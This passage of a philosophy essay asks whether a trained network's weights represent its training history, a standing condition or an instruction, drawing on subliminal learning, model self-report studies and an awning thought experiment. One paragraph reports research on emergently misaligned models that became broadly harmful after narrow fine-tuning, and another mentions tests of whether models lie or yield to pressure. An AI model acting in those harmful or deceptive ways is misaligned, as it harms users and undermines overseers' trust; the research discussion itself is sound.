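The preference was strong only at intermediate LoRA ranks and with the same opening instruction. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. They also recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the correction only where the model processed the word "Qwen". They conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA. That conclusion may be too general, since Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't say how it fine-tunes them.

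The amount of data also seems to matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a measure of the teacher's trait in the student rose from 2.0 with 10,000 training examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Nief and colleagues used 10,000, so some of their negative results might change with more data.

The information seems to be concentrated in a few tokens of the teacher's output, but not confined to them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token was for a teacher with the trait and for a neutral one. In sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference on average. The study of data scaling also trained without the first token in each example where the teacher departed from the original model. This lowered the measure of the trait,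 but the measure still rose from 1.1 to 7.1 as the data grew.

In these cases, the student's weights carry information about the teacher, and that information affects its answers. But the student just names an animal, without using the information as information about the teacher or the lists of numbers. The trait also has an odd history, because the teacher in the wolf experiment preferred wolves only because of an instruction. A student could presumably acquire the same preference from stories about wolves, which is another reason to doubt the "only if" in Skokowski's second premise.

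### What models report about themselves

If a network could describe how it came to behave as it does, this would be better evidence that it uses a trace as information about the past. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour they have learned without being trained to describe it. For example, a model fine-tuned to make risky economic choices may describe itself as inclined to take risks. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the simplest possible, is enough to produce this ability.

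The statement "I tend to take risks" reports a disposition, and it would be just as true of a model whose designer had set its weights by hand. "I was trained on examples of risky choices" reports a history. A model with information about how models are usually made could infer the second statement from the first, so even a correct statement about training does not have to draw on a trace of that training.

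*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that became harmful in many ways after fine-tuning on a narrow task also described themselves as more harmful. After further training made their behaviour safer, their descriptions of themselves moved back as well. The descriptions therefore followed the models' present dispositions, even though the harmful stage was still part of their history. This is to be expected, because the questions were about what the models were like at the time, and it doesn't show whether the models could have reported the earlier stage.

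Researchers also dispute how far such reports depend on anything specific to the model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how they would act in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pressure or lie. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" were just as accurate as their answers about themselves, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. Larger and more advanced models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge.

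The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the models in *Looking Inward* were specially trained to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour could teach it to make some narrow predictions. But the fine-tuning changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict, and the improvement didn't extend broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

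A model can learn to follow a rule without learning to state it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to avoid certain ingredients when it suggested dishes. It followed the rule 90% of the time, up from 4%, but its score for listing its constraints on request stayed close to zero, falling from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to what it had learned, since other things it said about its behaviour were more accurate than a probe of its activations.

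A better test of whether a model can report its history would compare two models with the same disposition but different pasts. For example, one could acquire a preference for wolves from stories and the other from lists of numbers. If both models' output described only the preference, they would be reporting the disposition. It would be evidence that they were reporting their pasts if each could also correctly identify the kind of text it had learned from, without special training and more often than other models could guess it.

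## Which content stable learned structures have

A very small system shows more clearly than a large, complicated network what difference it makes whether weights represent the past, the present or nothing. Suppose an electric awning covers a washing line on nights when rain seems likely. A camera switches on one unit when the evening sky is red, and this unit is connected to a second one. If the second unit's activation is above 0.5, a motor pulls out the awning. The camera detects ten red skies, and rain follows seven of them. The system stores this proportion, 0.7, as the strength of the connection and then stops learning. From then on, the awning comes out whenever the evening sky is red.

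The 0.7 might mean that seven in ten past red skies brought rain, which would be historical content, or that red skies bring rain 70% of the time, which is a standing condition of the local climate. It might be an instruction to expect rain with a strength of 0.7 when the sky is red. It might also have no content and only play a causal role in making the awning work.

These readings differ when the ten skies were unrepresentative, when the climate changes, and when someone copies the value into a system that has never been exposed to a red sky. In the table, putting the awning out unnecessarily is as bad as letting the washing get wet, so the awning should come out only if rain is more likely than not.

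| What 0.7 means | Rain follows 40% of red skies, and the ten were a fluke | The rate was 70% but has fallen to 40% | A new system has a copy of the value, and the rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in ten of this system's past red skies brought rain | True | True | Not true, since it has met none |
| Red skies here bring rain 70% of the time | False | True at first, now false | True |
| On seeing a red sky, expect rain with strength 0.7 | Bad instruction | Good at first, now bad | Good instruction |
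| Nothing | Works badly | Worked well at first, now works badly | Works well |

The awning works well when red skies bring rain 70% of the time, and badly when they don't. On the historical reading, whether the value is true does not match how well the awning works. The value is true in the first case, where the awning comes out on too many dry nights, and false in the copied system, which works well. Even if the copied value is about the original system's skies, it would still be true in a copy installed in a desert where red skies never bring rain.

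### The past skies

Skokowski would say that the value carries content about the ten red skies, which caused it and explain why the awning comes out on red evenings. His argument from large numbers doesn't support this claim for such a small system, because a single connection could easily have a strength of 0.7 by accident.

The stored value does carry more information about the past skies than about the climate. Suppose there are 100 of these systems in a valley where rain follows 70% of red skies, and 100 in a drier valley where it follows 40%. After ten red skies each, on average 26.7 systems in the wet valley and 4.2 in the dry one will store exactly 0.7. A system with this value therefore has about an 86% chance of being from the wet valley. But if the system is working properly, rain certainly followed seven of its ten red skies. On Dretske's strict definition, the value carries information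 about the past skies but not the information that the climate is wet.

This doesn't settle what the value represents, because a state need not represent the condition with which it correlates best, as Shea's example of the milk in the fridge showed. The value also preserves little about the skies. The seven wet nights could have come in any of 120 orders, and an observer who didn't know how many skies there had been couldn't tell seven out of ten from 70 out of 100.

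A system that kept learning would also have to store the number of red skies it had observed. If the next red sky brings rain, seven out of ten becomes eight out of eleven, or 0.73, whereas 70 out of 100 becomes 71 out of 101, or 0.70. The stored number is a better candidate for historical content than the strength, because the next update will be the wrong size if the stored number doesn't match the number of past skies. But the stored number could represent how much evidence supports the strength. If someone copies both values into a new system, ten is the wrong count of the skies that the new system has observed, but it still makes the next update the right size.

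### Tonight's weather and the climate

None of the readings in the table is about tonight's weather. Like the rabbit's changed connections, the strength *w* stays the same from one occasion to the next, so for any one trained system,

P(rain tonight | *w* = 0.7) = P(rain tonight).

By contrast, the second unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.7 on a red evening and controls the motor, so it is a good candidate for indicator content about tonight.

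The strength is more like the markings on a thermometer, which stay fixed while the column rises and falls. A thermometer maker might place the 0 and 100 marks by putting the thermometer in melting ice and then in boiling water. The marks result from those two events, but they are correct if the column still reaches them at those temperatures, regardless of how they were made.

The standing condition is also a present condition in a broad sense, since the climate has a certain rate of rain now. Strengths covary with this rate across the two valleys. But once a system stops learning, its strength no longer changes with the climate, so it indicates at best what the rate was when learning stopped.

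A system that keeps learning is closer to an ordinary indicator. Suppose the rate of rain after red skies falls from 70% to 40%, and the system observes 30 more red skies, 12 of them followed by rain. If it gives all 40 skies equal weight, its strength becomes 19/40, or 0.475. If it instead moves the strength a tenth of the way towards each new result, the older skies gradually lose their influence, and the strength will be about 0.41 on average. The second value is a worse record of the 40 skies but a better estimate of the current climate, so the rule that produces it is some evidence that the strength is about the climate. Equal weighting is not evidence that the strength is about the past skies, because it is also a good way to estimate a rate that doesn't change.

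### Weights as maps

Some philosophers base the content of learned structures on their resemblance to what they represent. A map resembles a valley because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between villages, even though the marks look nothing like villages. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this second-order resemblance because it holds between relations rather than individual parts.

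Paul Churchland (2012), in *Plato's Camera*, argues that training shapes a network's space of possible activations into a map of some domain, such as colours or faces. The activation at any moment marks a position on that map, which changes with every input, while the map itself changes only when the weights do. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain that Churchland replaces truth with "representational success" in an account of knowledge that doesn't depend on states such as believing that something is so. O'Brien and Opie (2006), in *How Do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, attribute representational capacities to the weights themselves, based on an analysis of the weights of several simulated networks.

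A single strength has too little structure to be much of a map, so suppose the awning has learned about three kinds of sky. Its strengths are 0.1 for clear skies, 0.4 for grey and 0.7 for red, and the actual rates of rain are 15%, 35% and 60%. The strengths have the same order as the rates and roughly the same spacing.

However, the strengths resemble the past skies even more closely than they resemble the climate. If rain followed exactly one, four and seven out of ten skies of each kind, the strengths match that record perfectly. If they represented whatever they resembled most, they would represent these samples, as on the historical reading, and not the climate. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, raises the more general problem that a set of internal states is likely to be structurally similar to many outside conditions. These strengths could match the heights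 of three children just as well. She also points out that representation, unlike similarity, works in only one direction. Even if the strengths represent the rates of rain, the rates don't represent the strengths. An account based on similarity therefore also has to appeal to something else, such as how the states are used.

Shea does this by requiring that the system exploit the correspondence. The awning described so far doesn't, because on a red evening only the 0.7 has any effect, and it makes no difference that it is larger than the 0.4. But suppose the battery can open the awning on only a few nights a month, so the system opens it only for the kind of sky with the highest strength. The order of the strengths now affects what the system does, and the system does well if the actual rates have the same order. The strengths then plausibly form a very simple map of the climate, but we could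 say the map was about the climate and not the past only after we gave the system a use for it.

### Instructions and tacit knowledge

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in knowing facts about it. For example, a boy can know how to ride a bike without being able to say what he learned. On this model, the 0.7 belongs to the system's ability to deal with red skies, and we could express its content as an instruction.

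The value isn't much like a belief. Stich (1978) distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help produce beliefs or behaviour but are largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning. Someone who believes that red skies bring rain 70% of the time can use this belief to make a bet or advise a friend, whereas the awning's 0.7 can only help move the motor. But having only one use doesn't make the value an instruction, since a state with only one use could still describe the climate.

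To separate an instruction from a description, we need a case in which the most useful strength differs from the actual rate. Suppose wet washing is four times as bad as an unneeded awning, and rain follows only 30% of red skies. On a red evening, the average loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if the awning stays in and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it is pulled out. The motor still responds only to activations above 0.5, so a system that learned from these losses might settle on a strength of 0.6. That strength is false as a description, because it is twice the actual rate, but good as an instruction, because it makes the motor pull the awning out.

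Suppose the same strength also controls the lid of a rain barrel, which likewise opens when the strength is above 0.5. Opening the lid on a dry night is four times as bad as missing the rain on a wet one. At a rate of 30% the lid should stay shut, but a strength of 0.6 would open it. One strength can work for both devices if it matches the actual rate and each device has its own threshold, 0.2 for the awning and 0.8 for the lid. The more uses a stored value has, the more reason we have to think it describes something.

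The instructional reading has a further difficulty. A system can normally fail to follow an instruction, but the awning's connection passes on a strength of 0.7 whenever it works at all, so the system can hardly fail to follow this one. If the washing gets wet, the reason is usually that the instruction didn't suit the climate, and we explain that by the rate of rain. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005) describes an old argument that a system can't represent every rule it follows. If it needed a further rule to apply each rule, it would never get started, so it has to carry out some rules directly. The awning's connection looks like one of these, so it may be better to say that the connection carries out an instruction than that it represents one.

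Another possibility is that the content is tacit. *Structural Content* aims to explain how a system can carry representational content without an explicit representation. Such content could be an instruction, but it could also be about the learning history, as Skokowski's account holds, or about the climate.

It is harder to say where such content is in larger networks. Suppose the camera has two units. A red sky switches on both, an orange sky only the first, and a pink sky only the second. If their connections to the forecasting unit have strengths of 0.4 and 0.3, that unit's activation is 0.7 for red, 0.4 for orange and 0.3 for pink. No connection has a strength of 0.7, and if learning strengthened the first connection to suit orange skies, the response to red skies would change too. Steiner calls this superpositional storage and notes that the same connections can store several contents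 even when the system is using none of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report a similar problem in trained networks, where individual neurons and parameters often don't match any meaningful function. They doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts.

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans suggested a way to identify tacit knowledge. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker might understand them through 100 separate dispositions, and another through 20, one for each word. Both would understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker stopped understanding a word, they would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. Similarly, damage to the awning's first connection would affect its response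 to both red and orange skies. This is evidence that the two responses have a common cause inside the system, but it doesn't show whether that cause describes the weather, gives an instruction or has no content.

### Whether such structures represent at all

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey argues that cognitive scientists apply the notion of representation too widely, especially in newer theories of the brain. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a blog post about the book, outlines his argument. He accepts that an internal model can represent what it models. He also accepts the representations needed to explain a task as a series of smaller tasks with their own inputs and outputs, such as the numbers in the steps of a calculation. But he denies that a detector represents something just because its function is to respond to it, and that there are tacit representations. Connectionist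 theories, which explain thinking through networks of simple units, rely on both detectors and tacit representations. Ramsey concludes that if these theories are right, they explain thinking without representations.

Ramsey holds that a state counts as a representation only if it does a job recognisably like that of a map or a sentence. Being one link in a chain of causes isn't enough. Egan lists further conditions that Ramsey sets, including that the content should matter to what the state does, and that a theory shouldn't count obviously non-representational things as representations.

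An old shoe shows why the last condition matters. Past walks have moulded the shoe to its owner's foot, and it is comfortable because its shape suits the foot now. It will fit badly if the owner broke it in with thick socks, or if the foot later swells, but it will fit a stranger whose feet are the same shape. These three cases match the three columns of the table, yet nobody would say that the shoe represents a foot or a series of walks. The table therefore helps us decide what the awning's strength would represent if it represented anything, but it doesn't show that the strength represents anything.

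O'Brien and Opie could accept Ramsey's standard and argue that weights meet it. Morgan (2013) explains in *Representations gone mental* that supporters of structural representations think these structures represent because they function as internal models of external systems. Ramsey counts models as representations, so the disagreement would be about whether trained weights function as a model. The case for this is stronger for the awning that compares strengths to save its battery than for the awning that only responds to red skies.

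Rupert argues that detectors in the brain could be representations even though they rely on correlations that are common in nature. If we rejected scientific concepts because they rely on something that also occurs elsewhere, he argues, we would have to reject nearly every concept outside fundamental physics. The copying of DNA, for example, depends partly on electrostatic forces, which act throughout the universe, but biologists are still right to treat it as a distinct process.

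Ramsey told Rupert that his main worry was instead that a detector in a brain seems to do the same job as a part of a thermostat, since both just pass effects along. Rupert answers that a mental representation must belong to a system whose organisation explains intelligent behaviour, and must help guide behaviour towards the thing it represents. It must also play this role because of processes characteristic of cognition, such as backpropagation. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges help a person see a table. The person may then put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep someone out, so the cells do much more than trigger one fixed response.

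This reply works well for detectors but less well for weights, which Rupert doesn't claim it covers. In his account, changes in connection strengths are among the processes that can turn a detector into a representation, which doesn't imply that the strengths are themselves representations. It is also unclear what behaviour the 0.7 would guide, since the awning deals with tonight's rain, which the activation tracks, and not with the long-term rate.

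Rupert's conditions exclude the shoe, since no cognitive process shaped it. They would probably exclude the awning too, because one motor and one connection are hardly enough for intelligent behaviour. The same connection in a bird's brain might meet the conditions if the bird used it to decide when to feed, where to shelter and how far to fly. Under these conditions, whether the connection's strength represents anything would depend on the system around it, as well as on how the strength arose and what it covaries with.

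### Content as a way of explaining

Egan thinks the contents we assign depend partly on what we want to explain. A frog has an internal state that makes it snap at flies. Someone studying how frogs survive in their surroundings might say the state represents flies, while someone studying the frog's visual system might say it represents small, dark, moving things. Egan doesn't think any natural relation between the frog and the fly makes one answer right regardless of what we want to explain.

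In Egan's view, a computational theory describes the mathematical function that a system computes, the steps and physical states involved, and how those states normally covary with the surroundings. This is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails. For the awning, the theory would be that it multiplies the input by 0.7 and compares the result with 0.5, and that rain follows, say, 40% of red skies. This already explains why the awning often comes out on dry nights. Saying what the 0.7 represents adds what Egan calls an intentional gloss, which connects the theory to the ability we wanted to understand.

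The first three readings of the 0.7 would then be compatible. We could describe it as the local rate of rain when explaining how the awning responds to the weather, as a record when explaining what happened during training, and as a setting when telling an engineer how to adjust it. Some descriptions would still be ruled out. Egan says that we could treat a system's states as representing stock prices only if they tracked the market. She also doubts that a state's past function is always the best guide to its content when we want to know how a mechanism works now.

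Rupert objects that cognitive science describes behaviour in terms of things outside the body. A psychologist records that someone said hello to John, not just that certain muscles moved. He argues that if the data include such descriptions, then describing an internal state as representing John is no more a gloss than they are. Shea similarly holds that even with a complete account of the neural causes of behaviour, we would understand behaviour much less well if we didn't know what the neural activity was about.

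These objections have little force for the original awning, because we lose nothing by describing it without content. They have more force for the version that also controls the rain barrel. The awning and the lid have different thresholds and different drawbacks, but a wrong strength can make both of them fail. Saying that the system has the rate of rain wrong explains both failures together. Egan could reply that a list of the strength, the thresholds and the actual rate explains them too. That list is short for such a simple system, but it would be much longer for an animal that used the same stored value in dozens of ways.

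### Memories of single events

Memories of particular events seem to be the clearest examples of lasting structures that represent the past. In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, now represent it, and do so because of a trace that the experience left. In one of their examples, a painter paints a detailed farmyard that he believes he invented, but his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher say that he is remembering the farmyard without realising it.

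They saw that an ordinary causal link isn't enough for remembering. Suppose a man tells a friend about an accident, forgets it completely, and later learns about it again from the friend. The accident is a cause of what he now says, but he isn't remembering it. They therefore required the trace to be a structural analogue of the experience. Roughly, differences in what the person experienced should correspond to differences in the trace, as the groove of a record varies with the music.

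The awning's strength doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose one of the ten red skies came on the evening before a wedding, and the rain ruined the flowers. Without that evening, the strength would have been six out of nine, or 0.67, so the evening helped cause the actual value of 0.7. But nothing in the strength corresponds to the flowers or the wedding, and any other wet night would have had the same effect. A guest's memory of the evening can be wrong about the colour of the flowers, but the strength can't, because it doesn't represent them.

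Memories in the brain may be stored more like the strength than Martin and Deutscher supposed. In *Representing the Past*, Sarah Robins (2016) considers later versions of their theory, in which traces are patterns spread over many connections that also store other events. The theory requires that we can follow each memory's causal history back to its own event, and she argues that such traces don't let us do this. She also distinguishes how a trace gets its content from what makes it a memory trace rather than some other kind of representation.

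Kourken Michaelian's *Mental Time Travel* (2016) gives up the causal requirement. He holds that remembering is imagining the past with a reliable system, and that the person need not have kept any information from the event. Markus Werning's *Predicting the Past from Minimal Traces* (2020) keeps the causal link but argues that the trace has no representational content. On his view, the brain constructs the content when the person remembers, using general knowledge as well as the trace. If he is right, stored traces are much like weights as Ramsey sees them, and only the active memory represents the past.

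If some traces do represent the past, it can't be only because past events caused them and they resemble those events. A footprint in dried mud was made by a foot and has its shape, but it doesn't represent anything to the mud. The difference may again lie in how the trace is used. Suppose the wedding guest remembers promising to pay for new flowers, and pays because of that memory. She owes the money only if she made the promise, so whether her memory led her to do the right thing depends on a past event. By contrast, whether the awning should come out on a red evening depends only on the weather that follows.

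The awning's 0.7 could acquire a use like this. Suppose the makers charge the owner for each wet night among the ten on which the system learned, and a billing program in the awning calculates that number by multiplying 0.7 by ten. The bill is correct only if it rained on seven of those ten nights. If the rate of rain later falls to 40%, the motor will work better with a strength of 0.4, but the bill should still be for seven nights.
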